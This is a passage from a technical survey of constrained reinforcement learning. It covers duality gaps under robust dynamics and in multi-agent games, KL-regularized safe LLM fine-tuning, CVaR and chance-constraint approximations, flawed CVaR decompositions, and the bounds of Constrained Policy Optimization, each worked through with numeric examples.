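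In their grid world with a safe and an unsafe bridge, Paternain and colleagues merged neighboring cells into blocks and made the agent act the same way throughout each block. The duality gap grew with the size of the blocks, and when the blocks were very large, the agent could not learn a successful policy. They also caution that commonly used networks often output only the mean of an action, and sometimes its variance. Such a policy cannot steer left around a pillar half the time and right the other half, because the mean of the two directions points at the pillar. Making the network larger doesn't help if its output still has this form.

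Training adds another error, because the dual value is an upper bound on the best safe reward only if the algorithm finds the global maximum of the Lagrangian over policies. Training a network usually reaches a local maximum, so the computed value may be lower than the reward of a safe policy that training did not find.

### Bounds for language models

Developers who fine-tune a language model usually penalize it for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) shows that this penalty makes the objective strictly concave if the policy can be any distribution over responses. The average-cost constraint is linear, so strong duality holds under Slater's condition and the optimal policy is unique.

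For fixed multipliers, the best policy even has a formula. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, write it as

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(S(x, y) / β),

where x is the prompt, y the response, π_ref the reference model, and S the reward plus the constraint scores weighted by their multipliers. They tried it on a problem with two responses, one of which may have a probability of at most 0.3, as in the one-state example. The reference model already gives that response a probability of 0.3. The KL penalty breaks the tie at the optimal multiplier, as the entropy bonus did earlier, and makes 0.3 the only maximizer. Standard primal-dual updates still failed to converge at the chosen step sizes, while an optimistic version did converge.

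A real language model produces all its responses from shared parameters, so changing its answer to one prompt also changes its answers to others. The problem is nonconvex in these parameters, and guarantees for trained models include an error term:

- *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), on training models to turn questions into database queries, bounds the gap mainly by ν, the error with which the model can approximate an arbitrary policy. If ν is zero, so is the gap.
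- Li and colleagues prove that their final policy converges to the optimum over all distributions, but only to a neighborhood of the optimum when the policy depends on parameters. The bound on the remaining error approaches 2g/(1 − ρ), where g reflects the error of each update and ρ is the factor by which the distance to the optimum shrinks per update. If ρ is 0.99, the bound is 200 times g.
- *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) bounds both the loss of reward and the constraint violation, in an analysis that gives every pair of prompt and response its own entry in a table.

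These bounds are difficult to compute for a large model. Measuring ν requires comparing the model with every possible policy. The error g also depends on the probability of the model's least likely response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, at least one 100-token response must have a probability below one in 10⁴⁵⁰.

Li and colleagues also trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, deliberately choosing large step sizes to make the standard method unstable. The optimistic method met the safety constraint and had better average scores for both helpfulness and safety. These scores came from the same reward and cost models used in training. The experiment tests stability, not the size of the duality gap. Even a small gap would not make the models produced during training safe. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026)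 notes that earlier analyses of Safe RLHF guarantee at most that the constraint holds on average over training.

### Dynamics known only within a range

Engineers rarely know transition probabilities exactly. A robust CMDP scores each policy by its worst case over a set of possible transition probabilities. The worst case for reward may differ from the worst case for safety, which can create a duality gap even for a single agent with unrestricted action probabilities.

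Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove this with a two-state example in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. The example can be pictured as a machine that is either working or in maintenance. While working, the machine earns 1 per step and can either carry on or request maintenance. The designer knows only that a request succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. After one step of maintenance, the machine always returns to work. The discount factor is 0.5, and the discounted number of maintenance steps must be at least 0.1 in the worst case.

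Let x be the probability that the working machine requests maintenance. Reward is lowest if requests succeed often, because the machine then works less. Maintenance is lowest if they rarely succeed. The two worst cases are

reward = 16 / (8 + 3x), with success probability 0.75,

maintenance = v = 2x / (8 + x), with success probability 0.25.

Eliminating x gives

reward = 3 / (1 + v) − 1.

This curve is convex in v, but the zero-gap proof needs the best reward to be a concave function of the requirement. The Lagrangian bound follows the straight line between the curve's endpoints, which are never requesting maintenance (v = 0, reward 2) and always requesting it (v = 2/9, reward 16/11). At v = 0.1, the line gives a reward of 1.755, while the true optimum is 1.727.

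| Policy | Worst-case reward | Worst-case maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Never request | 2 | 0 |
| Request with probability 8/19 | 1.727 | 0.1 |
| Always request | 1.455 | 0.222 |
| Before each run, draw "always" with probability 0.45, otherwise "never" | 1.755 on average | 0.1 on average |

The gap is 0.027, or 1.6 percent of the optimal reward. It can be larger if the engineers know less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a success probability between 0.05 and 0.95, and a requirement of half the maintenance the machine can guarantee, the gap is more than 10 percent.

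Ma and colleagues set the requirement to 1 in their example and report a gap of 21/22. But no policy can guarantee more than 2/9 with their parameters, so that problem has no solution. Their formulas for the primal and dual values do give a valid counterexample when the requirement is 0.1.

The gap affects the policy as well as the bound. When the gap is zero, the best safe policy is among the policies that maximize the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers. Here the optimal multiplier is 27/11, and the only maximizers are "never request" and "always request." The first gets no maintenance, and the second earns 16 percent less than the best safe policy. Ma and colleagues note that a primal-dual algorithm can still converge to a good policy when the gap is positive, though they propose a method without multipliers.

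Ignoring the uncertainty would restore strong duality but not safety. If an engineer assumes that requests succeed half the time, the best policy requests maintenance with probability 0.21. If requests actually succeed a quarter of the time, the machine gets about half the maintenance it needs under that policy.

### Two results that seem to conflict

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, prove that the duality gap of a robust constrained problem is zero if Slater's condition holds. This is consistent with the counterexample because they use a different set of policies. Their agent draws a deterministic policy before each episode and follows it to the end. They define the value of this mixture of policies as the average of the policies' worst-case values, which is linear in the mixing weights, so the gap disappears.

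The last row of the table is a mixture of this kind. It earns 0.45 × 16/11 + 0.55 × 2 = 1.755, which equals the dual value. Its average maintenance is 0.45 × 2/9 = 0.1, but in 55 percent of runs the machine never requests maintenance.

In an ordinary CMDP, a memoryless policy could reproduce the mixture's frequencies, but here the policy required depends on how often requests succeed. It must request maintenance with probability 0.42 to match the mixture's maintenance when the success probability is 0.25, but with probability 0.37 to match the mixture's reward when the success probability is 0.75. No single memoryless policy does both, so the occupancy-measure argument fails.

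Drawing lots helps only because of the constraint. In this example, the uncertainty about each state-action pair is independent of the others, a property called sa-rectangularity. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain that without constraints such a problem has an optimal policy that is memoryless and deterministic. With more general uncertainty, the best policy may have to depend on the history even without a constraint.

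Averaging worst cases is a cautious way to value a mixture. If the same transition probabilities apply whichever policy the agent draws, the mixture's average reward and maintenance can't be lower than these averages. Whether the mixture is acceptable depends on the requirement's purpose. It may suit a company that must keep a maintenance crew busy, but not one whose machines become dangerous without maintenance.

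Even with a zero gap, the dual problem may be hard to solve. Reward and constraints have different worst cases, so for fixed multipliers, the best action in one state can depend on the policy in the other states. Zhang and colleagues prove that the usual method of choosing the best action state by state does not work in general. They give an efficient algorithm for a special kind of uncertainty called R-contamination, in which the next state is arbitrary with a fixed probability and otherwise follows the known model.

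### Agents that choose independently

The zero-gap theorem applies to several robots controlled by one computer, because they can count as a single agent whose action is the combination of all their actions. It no longer applies if each robot must randomize independently. The probability of a joint action is then the product of the robots' individual probabilities, and the average of two such products is generally not another product. The set of possible policies is therefore not convex, even when policies are written as frequencies of joint actions.

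Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* that these games can have a duality gap. In a Markov potential game, whenever one agent changes its policy, a single function called the potential changes by the same amount as that agent's expected reward does. If all agents share one reward, the potential is the expected value of that reward. The constraints are coupled, which means that they depend on what the agents do together, as a limit on collisions does.

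The counterexample, from a longer 2023 version of the paper, has one state and two agents with a shared reward. For example, suppose two robots each deliver half of an order by either the main route or a shortcut. The halves are worth less if they arrive at different times, and the shortcut is hazardous when both robots use it.

| | Robot 2 takes main route | Robot 2 takes shortcut |
|---|---|---|
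| Robot 1 takes main route | reward 3, cost 0 | reward 2, cost 0 |
| Robot 1 takes shortcut | reward 2, cost 0 | reward 4, cost 1 |

If the robots take the shortcut with probabilities x and y, the expected reward is 3 − x − y + 3xy and the expected cost is xy, which can be at most 1/2. The best safe choice is x = y = √(1/2), or about 0.71, which gives an expected reward of 3.09. The best Lagrangian bound is 3.5, at λ = 1, so the gap is 0.41, or 13 percent of the best safe reward.

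At this multiplier, two pairs of policies maximize the Lagrangian. If both robots always take the main route, they are safe and earn 3, less than the optimum. If both always take the shortcut, they earn 4 at twice the permitted cost. A shared coin toss between these two pairs would earn 3.5 at an expected cost of exactly 1/2. If each robot tosses its own coin, they take different routes half the time and earn only 2.75.

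The 2023 version also gives a reward of 3, rather than 2, when the robots take different routes. Both the true optimum and the dual value are then 3.5, so the gap is zero. But at λ = 1, the Lagrangian is the same for every pair of policies, including the pair in which both robots always take the shortcut. A primal-dual method could therefore return an unsafe policy whether or not there is a gap.

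The same problem occurred in a simulation in which two agents crossed a 4-by-4 grid to a common target, with their expected number of collisions limited to 0.1. One policy obtained by solving the dual problem directly made them collide once in every run, ten times the limit. But Alatur and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Lagrangian methods did well on cooperative tasks, though without theoretical guarantees.

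Their own algorithm starts from a safe joint policy and improves one agent's policy at a time while the others stay fixed. Each agent then solves an ordinary CMDP, for which strong duality holds. On the grid, the agents collided with probability 0.1, the maximum allowed. The algorithm converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain much by changing its own policy within the constraints. That equilibrium may not be the best one. If both delivery robots start on the main route, neither gains by switching alone, so they stay there and earn 3 instead of 3.09.

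*Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024) proposes a method in which agents solve a series of problems, each with an added penalty for large changes from the agents' current policies. Strong duality holds for each of these problems, even where it fails for the original game, and the method reaches an approximate equilibrium.

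## Convex stand-ins for probability and tail-risk limits

A chance constraint limits the probability that harm occurs. Let F(x, ξ) measure how far plan x goes past a safety limit when the random conditions turn out to be ξ. The constraint is then

P(F(x, ξ) > 0) ≤ α,

where α might be 5 percent. In a finite CMDP, a limit on expected cost can express such a constraint exactly. Planners that choose continuous quantities, such as positions or thrusts, generally lack this option, and their chance constraints are usually nonconvex.

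### Why a probability limit is nonconvex

Suppose a robot waits at position x in a corridor. On 4 percent of days a cart rolls in from the left and hits the robot unless x ≥ 1. On another 4 percent a cart rolls in from the right and hits it unless x ≤ −1. At x = 1 or x = −1, only one of the carts can hit the robot, so the risk is 4 percent. At x = 0 either cart can hit it, so the risk is 8 percent. A 5 percent limit therefore allows x = 1 and x = −1 but not the point halfway between them.

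In general, the planner may violate the safety constraint under any set of conditions whose total probability is at most α. Each choice of conditions gives a set of plans that are safe under all the others, and the feasible set is the union of these sets. Jiang and Chen (2026) note in *Tightening CVaR Approximations via Scenario-Wise Scaling for Chance-Constrained Programming* that optimizing over this union is NP-hard even when F is linear in the plan and ξ has finitely many possible values.

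Some probability limits are convex without approximation. If F is linear in the plan and its random coefficients are normally distributed, a 5 percent limit on the probability that F exceeds zero means that the mean of F plus 1.64 standard deviations must be at most zero, which is a convex constraint. But Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, call the combination of a convex feasible set and an easily computed probability a "rare commodity." For example, if the coefficients are distributed uniformly over a box, the feasible set is convex for α below one half, but the probability is hard to compute accurately.

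The Gaussian distribution may also be the wrong model. Spacecraft thrusters sometimes shut down without warning, and the Dawn probe had more than 15 such outages. Shrivastava and Oguri (2026), in *MASTO*, point out that the usual Gaussian models capture these failures poorly. A plan with a margin of 1.64 standard deviations can then have a risk well above 5 percent.

### Deriving the CVaR bound

The violation probability is the average of a step function that equals 1 when F is positive and 0 otherwise. Nemirovski and Shapiro replace the step with a convex function that never falls below it. For any t > 0, the function max(0, 1 + F/t) is at least 1 when F is positive and at least 0 otherwise, so

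P(F > 0) ≤ E[max(0, F + t)] / t.

If the right side is at most α for some t, the chance constraint holds. Multiplying by t, dividing by α and writing τ for −t turns this condition into

τ + E[max(0, F − τ)] / α ≤ 0.

Minimizing the left side over τ gives the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of F, the mean of F over the worst fraction α of outcomes. So the replacement requires the worst 5 percent of outcomes to be safe on average. If they are, at least one of them is safe, and so is every outcome outside the worst 5 percent.

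When F is convex in the plan, the CVaR constraint is convex too. It is a convex restriction because every plan it allows also meets the chance constraint. Nemirovski and Shapiro show that no other convex replacement for the step function gives a tighter bound of this kind.

Even the tightest bound can reject a plan that easily meets the chance constraint. Suppose a plan exceeds its limit by 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays below it with a margin of 1. The violation probability is 1 percent, well within a limit of 5 percent. But the worst 5 percent of outcomes consist of the 1 percent with a loss of 100 and another 4 percent with a value of −1, so

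CVaR = (0.01 × 100 − 0.04 × 1) / 0.05 = 19.2.

The plan violates the CVaR constraint, which requires a value of at most zero. With these probabilities and a margin of 1, a loss of at most 4 would satisfy the constraint.

### How much caution costs

For a normally distributed F, the 5 percent CVaR constraint requires a margin of 2.06 standard deviations, while the probability constraint it replaces requires 1.64. The actual probability of a violation is then about 2 percent, less than half of what the designer allowed. At a limit of 0.1 percent, the required margins are 3.37 and 3.09, so the relative difference shrinks. It shrinks less, or not at all, when extreme losses are more common than under a normal distribution.

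Replacing a chance constraint with a CVaR constraint loses nothing in one special case. *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance* (2018) studies constraints that must hold for every distribution close to a set of N samples. If α, the allowed probability of violation, is at most 1/N, the two constraints allow exactly the same plans. With 1,000 samples, this covers limits of 0.1 percent or less.

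Jiang and Chen trace part of the loss to how F is scaled in each scenario. Multiplying F by a positive number in any one scenario doesn't change whether the plan is safe in that scenario, but it changes the CVaR. In the example above, multiplying F by 25 in the safe scenarios raises the margin from 1 to 25. The CVaR becomes (1 − 0.04 × 25) / 0.05 = 0, so the constraint accepts the plan.

Jiang and Chen prove that suitable factors make the CVaR problem exact whenever the best plan is strictly safe in scenarios with a total probability above 1 − α. But finding the best factors is NP-hard, so the reformulation doesn't remove the original difficulty. Their algorithms search for good factors but aren't guaranteed to find the best ones.

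The ordinary CVaR bound loses at least as much as the improvements they found, since the true optimum may be better still. On problems with several constraints and 3,000 scenarios, the objective improved by 1.4 percent on average. On a portfolio problem, it improved by about 2.4 percent at a risk limit of 5 percent and by 9 percent at a limit of 30 percent. *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) likewise reports that CVaR solutions are often overly conservative compared with exact formulations that use yes-or-no variables. In the worst case, the CVaR problem has no solution even though the original problem does.

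### When severity should count

Rejecting the plan with a loss of 100 may be the right decision. If F measures the force of a collision, an excess of 0.1 in 1 percent of runs is much less serious than an excess of 100. A chance constraint treats the two alike, so it does nothing to limit the damage in scenarios where the plan already violates the limit. The CVaR constraint accepts the plan with the smaller excess, which has a CVaR of −0.78, and rejects the other.

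A designer who cares about severity should therefore use CVaR as the safety limit itself, rather than as an approximation. Rescaling individual scenarios would then be a mistake, because it would again allow the collision with a force of 100.

This argument depends on F being a reasonable measure of harm. Distance past a safety boundary may not be one, since a drone that flies 10 centimeters into a wall is no worse off than one that flies in 5. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) adds that CVaR bounds may become vacuous if F can be infinite with positive probability. For example, if a designer sets F to infinity for death, any plan with a nonzero chance of death has an infinite CVaR.

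CVaR also lets safe outcomes in the tail offset unsafe ones. A plan with a loss of 100 in 1 percent of runs passes if the next-worst 4 percent have margins of 25. To prevent this, a designer can count every safe outcome as zero, as RePO does, and set a positive limit on the CVaR. That plan then has a 5 percent CVaR of 20, however large its margins are.

### Splitting the risk across time steps

A robot that follows a path must avoid harm at every step, and the probability of at least one violation is hard to compute when the steps depend on each other. Boole's inequality gives a simple bound:

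P(violation at any step) ≤ sum of P(violation at each step).

If a path has 100 steps and the total risk may be at most 5 percent, limiting the risk at each step to 0.05 percent is enough. Any other split also works if the parts add up to no more than the total. Nemirovski and Shapiro use the same method for problems with several constraints.

How much Boole's inequality gives up depends on whether violations coincide. For a risk of 0.05 percent at each of 100 steps, it bounds the risk for the whole path at 5 percent. If violations are independent, the true risk is 4.88 percent, so almost nothing is lost. But suppose the robot may have misjudged the position of a wall that runs along its path, so that it hits the wall at every step or at none. The total risk is then 0.05 percent, and the bound overstates it a hundredfold.

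If the error in the wall's position is normally distributed, the robot needs a clearance of 1.64 standard deviations to keep its total risk at 5 percent. The equal split requires 3.29, about twice as much. Dividing the same path into 1,000 steps raises the required clearance to 3.89, even though the robot and the wall are unchanged.

Splitting the allowed risk unevenly can recover some of the loss. If only 10 of the 100 steps pass near an obstacle, the planner can assign almost the whole 5 percent to them. Each gets about 0.5 percent, and the required clearance falls to 2.58 standard deviations.

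Setting a risk limit for each time step, without dividing a total limit among the steps, can allow too much risk overall. Shrivastava and Oguri plan transfers between orbits in the Earth–Moon system and require the spacecraft to stay outside a safety zone with at least a given probability at each time step. If the allowed risk were 0.1 percent per step over 100 steps, Boole's inequality would guarantee only that the risk for the whole transfer is at most 10 percent. Reading the 0.1 percent as the risk for the whole transfer could understate that risk by as much as a factor of 100.

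### Sampling scenarios

A planner that can simulate the random conditions can draw N scenarios and require the plan to be safe in all of them. It doesn't need a formula for the distribution. If F is convex in the plan, the resulting problem is also convex.

The result depends on the draw, so any guarantee involves a second probability. Nemirovski and Shapiro cite a theorem by Calafiore and Campi for convex problems with n decision variables. Under mild conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the optimal plan for the samples meets the chance constraint if

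N ≥ (2n/α) ln(12/α) + (2/α) ln(2/δ) + 2n.

Here α is the risk that the plan causes harm and δ is the risk that the sample was misleading. If the sample was misleading, the theorem puts no limit on how unsafe the plan could be.

The number n matters because the solver uses the sampled scenarios to choose the plan. A plan fixed in advance with a risk above 5 percent would pass all 90 random tests less than 1 percent of the time. But a solver with many variables can fit a plan closely to the 90 scenarios it receives and leave it unsafe in others. With 200 variables and α and δ both at 1 percent, the formula requires 285,063 scenarios.

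Fewer scenarios than the formula requires are often enough. On a portfolio problem with a risk limit of 5 percent, the formula required 14,684 scenarios, but Nemirovski and Shapiro got the best result with 550, and they checked the actual risk on 10,000 new simulations. Extra scenarios can slow down the solver and make the plan worse, because each one adds a constraint and moves the plan closer to one that is safe in every possible case. In the portfolio problem, the only investment with no risk of loss was cash, which earned no profit.

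They compared this method with their own Bernstein approximation, which replaces the step function with an exponential. The Bernstein approximation is looser than the CVaR bound but easier to compute when the random quantities are independent and have known, simple distributions. It too was very cautious. For an actual risk limit of 5 percent, the best nominal limit was 30 percent. After both methods were adjusted this way, the Bernstein solution was 2.2 percent better than the sampled one.

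Checking the plan afterwards takes many simulations when the permitted risk is tiny. For a limit of 0.1 percent and δ of 0.01 percent, the formula required about 1.26 million scenarios, and testing a finished plan at that level took more than 100,000 simulations, even when its risk was 10 percent below the limit. The theorem also requires F to be convex, so it doesn't directly cover a robot that must choose which way to go around a pillar.

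### A CVaR method that errs toward danger

CVaR causes a different problem when an agent makes decisions over time. Dynamic programming solves an ordinary MDP backward, by finding the best action in each state given the best later actions. This doesn't work directly for CVaR, because the worst 5 percent of all runs may include half of the runs through one state and none of those through another.

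Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proposed a way to avoid this problem. Their method adds a risk level to the state and finds the best action for every combination of the two. The risk level is the fraction of runs through that state that count toward the tail. Other researchers built on the method, including to plan the motion of automated vehicles.

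*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that the decomposition can choose the wrong policy however finely it divides the risk levels. In one of the paper's examples, a run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 always gives a reward of 200. In state 1 the agent chooses among three actions, called bold, idle and moderate here. The goal is to maximize the mean reward over the worst half of all runs.

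| Action in state 1 | Reward from that action | Worst half of all runs | Mean of worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 600 with probability 3/4, −600 with probability 1/4 | 12.5% at −600, 37.5% at 200 | 0 |
| Idle | 0 | 50% at 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 400 or −100 with equal probability | 25% at −100, 25% at 200 | 50 |

The moderate action is best, with a value of 50. To see what the 2015 method does, let w be the fraction of runs through state 1 that belong to the worst half. The fraction for state 2 is then 1 − w. For a fixed action, the correct CVaR is the smallest value over w of

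w × (mean of the worst fraction w in state 1) + (1 − w) × 200.

The method instead chooses the best action separately for each w and takes the minimum afterwards:

- If w is at most 1/2, idle is best in state 1 and pays 0. The total is 200(1 − w), which is at least 100.
- If w is at least 1/2, bold is best. The mean of its worst fraction w is 600 − 300/w, and the total is 400w − 100, which is again at least 100.

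The minimum is 100, at w = 1/2. At that point, bold and idle are both worth 0 in state 1 and moderate is worth −100. The method therefore selects bold or idle and predicts a CVaR of 100, but the true CVaR is 0 for either action.

The error comes from exchanging a maximum and a minimum. An agent must choose its action first, and the worst w for that action then determines the CVaR. The worst w is 1/4 for bold and 1 for idle. The calculation effectively lets the agent switch to idle when w is 1/4 and to bold when w is 1. Its answer is a valid upper bound on the best possible CVaR, just as a relaxed optimum is a valid bound, but the policy it produces may be far worse. Hau and colleagues can make the loss as large as they like by changing the rewards.

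### Why the decomposition fails

The decomposition gives the correct CVaR for a fixed policy that ignores the risk level, but it can give the wrong value when the action depends on the risk level. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, attribute this to three requirements that may contradict each other. The risk levels along each run must match the runs that make up the tail, they must add up correctly at every step, and each action must be the one the policy prescribes at that level.

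In the example, suppose the policy chooses idle at risk levels up to 1/2 and bold above that. The method assigns state 1 a level of 1/2, so the agent is idle. All runs through state 1 then yield 0 and make up the entire worst half, so the correct level is 1. But at level 1 the policy chooses bold, so no assignment of risk levels is consistent with what the agent does.

Godbout and Durand prove that the value computed for such a policy is never below its true CVaR, and that the two are equal exactly when a consistent assignment exists. The error can therefore only make a policy look safer than it is. The computed value is correct for some policies. For example, a policy that is moderate from level 1/2 upward and idle below it has a computed value of 50, which is its true CVaR. The method does not select this policy because the flawed policy has a computed value of 100.

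They also rule out a single policy that is optimal for every degree of caution, which is one of the method's main attractions. The best action in state 1 is idle if the goal concerns the worst 25 percent of runs, moderate for the worst 50 percent, and bold for the worst 75 percent. The risk level in state 1 is 1/2 in all three cases, so a single policy can't prescribe a different action for each.

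An engineer can still recompute the CVaR of the finished policy from its actual runs, which would give 0 instead of the predicted 100. Hau and colleagues prove that a similar decomposition is correct for value at risk, the threshold that separates the tail from the other outcomes. A chance constraint is a limit on this threshold. CVaR is easier to handle when the plan is a list of continuous quantities, but value at risk is easier to decompose over time. Hau and colleagues also show that a published decomposition for entropic value at risk, a more conservative measure related to CVaR, is wrong even for a fixed policy.

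Methods that add the accumulated reward to the state, much as the Sauté method adds the remaining budget, are unaffected. Their drawback is that accumulated reward has no natural bounds, whereas a risk level always lies between 0 and 1. They must also solve the problem separately for each degree of caution, though Godbout and Durand now recommend doing that anyway.

### Tail-risk limits and the duality gap

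The zero-gap theorem for CMDPs doesn't hold under a limit on the CVaR of a run's cost. Suppose a robot chooses once per run between a shortcut, with reward 1 and cost 1, and a detour, with reward 0 and cost 0. The 5 percent CVaR of the cost must be at most 0.5. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability p, the CVaR is 20p up to p = 0.05 and 1 for larger p. The best safe choice is therefore p = 0.025, with an expected reward of 0.025.

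The Lagrangian is largest either at p = 0, where it equals 0.5λ, or at p = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5λ. The best bound, reached at λ = 1, is 0.5, which is 20 times the true optimum. If the limit were on the average cost, a coin toss between the two routes would close the gap. It doesn't under the CVaR limit, because the worst 5 percent of runs all use the shortcut, which gives the coin toss a CVaR of 1.

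Strong duality holds in some risk-constrained problems. If the decision variables are continuous, the reward is concave in them and F is convex in them, then the CVaR problem is convex and Slater's condition is enough for strong duality. Slater's condition is also enough when a company limits the CVaR, taken across its warehouses, of the expected cost at each warehouse, provided that it may choose its robots' policy at random. The expected costs are linear in the probabilities of choosing each policy, and CVaR is a convex function of those costs, so the constraint is convex.

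For the CVaR of a single run's cost C, fixing the threshold τ restores strong duality. The limit "CVaR at most c" holds exactly when, for some τ,

E[max(0, C − τ)] ≤ α(c − τ).

For a fixed τ, this is a limit on an expected cost. Once the state includes the accumulated cost, the problem is an ordinary CMDP, and the zero-gap theorem applies under its usual conditions. In the shortcut example, τ = 0 gives p ≤ 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, which is correct. The planner still has to search over τ, and that search is generally not convex, but τ is a single number.

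## Linearizing the safety constraint at the current policy

Training changes a neural network's parameters in many small steps, and an algorithm can approximate the safety constraint again before each one. The algorithm measures the current policy's cost and how that cost responds to small parameter changes, then treats the response as linear. The approximation is accurate near the current policy and gets worse as the step gets longer.

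### One step of Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, developed the best-known algorithm of this kind, CPO. Each update begins with a batch of runs under the current policy πₖ. From these runs the algorithm estimates the cost advantage A_C(s, a), which is the extra expected cost of taking action a once in state s instead of following πₖ there. The surrogate cost of a new policy π is

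J_C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where J_C is the expected discounted cost. The average uses the actions of the new policy but the states that the old policy visits. The exact cost would require the states that the new policy visits, and there is no data on those yet. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* notes, the surrogate has the same value and gradient as the true cost at πₖ.

CPO maximizes a similar surrogate for reward while keeping the surrogate cost at or below the limit d and the new policy within a trust region around the old policy, πₖ. The trust region contains the policies whose KL divergence from πₖ, averaged over the states πₖ visits, is at most δ.

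This problem is still too slow to solve for a network with thousands of parameters, so Achiam and colleagues simplify it again. Let θ be the parameters, c the current policy's excess over the limit and b the gradient of the cost. The cost constraint becomes

c + bᵀ(θ − θₖ) ≤ 0,

and a quadratic function replaces the KL divergence. The resulting problem is convex, and its dual has only one variable for each cost limit and one for the trust region. Its solution may still break the surrogate limit, so a line search shortens the step until the estimated surrogate constraints hold.

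If the current policy is too far over the limit, no policy in the trust region satisfies the linear constraint. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and uses the whole trust region to reduce cost.

### How the surrogate can underestimate harm

In the warehouse example, the probability of harm is xy, where x is the probability of entering the aisle and y the probability of driving fast there. For a new policy with probabilities x′ and y′, the surrogate (ignoring discounting) is

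xy + y(x′ − x) + x(y′ − y).

The linear surrogate omits the product (x′ − x)(y′ − y), so it is too low if the robot becomes more likely both to enter the aisle and to drive fast in it.

Suppose the robot enters the aisle with probability x = 0.001 and, once there, drives fast with probability y = 0.01, and the limit on the probability of harm is 0.002. An update raises x to 0.005 and y to 1. The surrogate estimate of the new probability of harm is about 0.001, which is within the limit, but the true value is 0.005. A trust region with δ = 0.01 doesn't prevent this update, because the average KL divergence is only about 0.009. The old policy visits the aisle so rarely that even a complete change of behavior there hardly affects the average.

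### The worst-case bound

Achiam and colleagues prove that a policy that solves the surrogate problem has a cost of at most

d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy's actions in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the allowed excess is

0.141 × 0.99 / 0.0001 ≈ 1,400.

Researchers usually set the cost limit d to 25. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted cost of any policy is at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so with these values the bound rules out nothing.

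The trust region doesn't guarantee a small ε, because it limits only the average change in the policy, while ε depends on the state where the change matters most. Even if the KL divergence were at most 0.01 in every state and no action had an advantage above 1, ε could be as large as 0.14, which would allow an excess of about 200. To guarantee an excess of at most 2.5 with ε = 1, δ would have to be about 3 × 10⁻⁸, or 300,000 times smaller than 0.01.

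Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that does keep every policy within the limit. It adds to the surrogate cost a penalty that grows with the distance from the old policy. The sum is an upper bound on the true cost, so keeping the sum within the limit is a restriction of the original constraint. They decided against this update because the penalty is so steep for discount factors near 1 that the steps might be tiny. With the values above, a policy whose cost is 5 below the limit could move by a KL divergence of only about 10⁻⁷ if its surrogate cost stayed the same.

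The bound also assumes that the surrogate problem is solved exactly. The practical algorithm linearizes the surrogate and estimates its terms from samples, and the theorem doesn't cover the errors this introduces.

### Early tests

The first tests of CPO used simulated robots. In one task, a robot earned rewards for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. In another, it collected apples and had to avoid bombs. CPO kept the constraint value close to its limit in every task, and almost exactly at the limit for the simplest robot. A primal-dual method with the same trust region often overshot or undershot the limit. When a fixed penalty was used for a four-legged robot in the circle task, the constraint value was very large at a penalty weight of 1, and the robot never learned to earn rewards at a weight of 5.

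Part of CPO's success came from a safety margin. In most of these tests, Achiam and colleagues constrained a stricter cost that included the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state. This margin almost completely offset the approximation errors, although CPO nearly met the original limit without it.

CPO did worse on Safety Gym, a broader benchmark that Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They found that approximation errors kept CPO from fully satisfying the constraints. Simpler Lagrangian methods enforced them more reliably, despite tending to oscillate.

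### Unreachable limits and steep boundaries

Two algorithms from 2026 address different weaknesses of these updates. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) deals with trust regions that contain no safe policy. It introduces FCPO, which adds a slack variable to each cost limit so that the update can exceed the limit with a penalty of σ per unit. If σ is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier, the slack doesn't change the solution when the limits can be met. When they can't, the update still has a solution, so no separate recovery step is necessary. FCPO's worst-case bound is CPO's plus the slack, so it is no more informative than CPO's.

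*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) addresses overshoot. If a policy exceeds the limit by g and the cost has a gradient of length G, the shortest step back to the linearized boundary has length g/G. Ordinary Lagrangian updates don't account for this distance. With the same multiplier and learning rate, an update reduces the cost 100 times as much where G = 10 as where G = 1, so it may overshoot in the first case and barely help in the second. CSPO adds a correction divided by G², which aims to remove the same fraction of the violation regardless of G.

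The correction acts only after a policy has exceeded the limit, so it shortens violations but doesn't prevent them. On a simulated humanoid, recovery took 2.3 training epochs on average where the cost was least sensitive to the parameters and 6.2 where it was most sensitive. Belouadah and colleagues attribute the slower recovery to caution near steep boundaries. The correction left reward almost unchanged.

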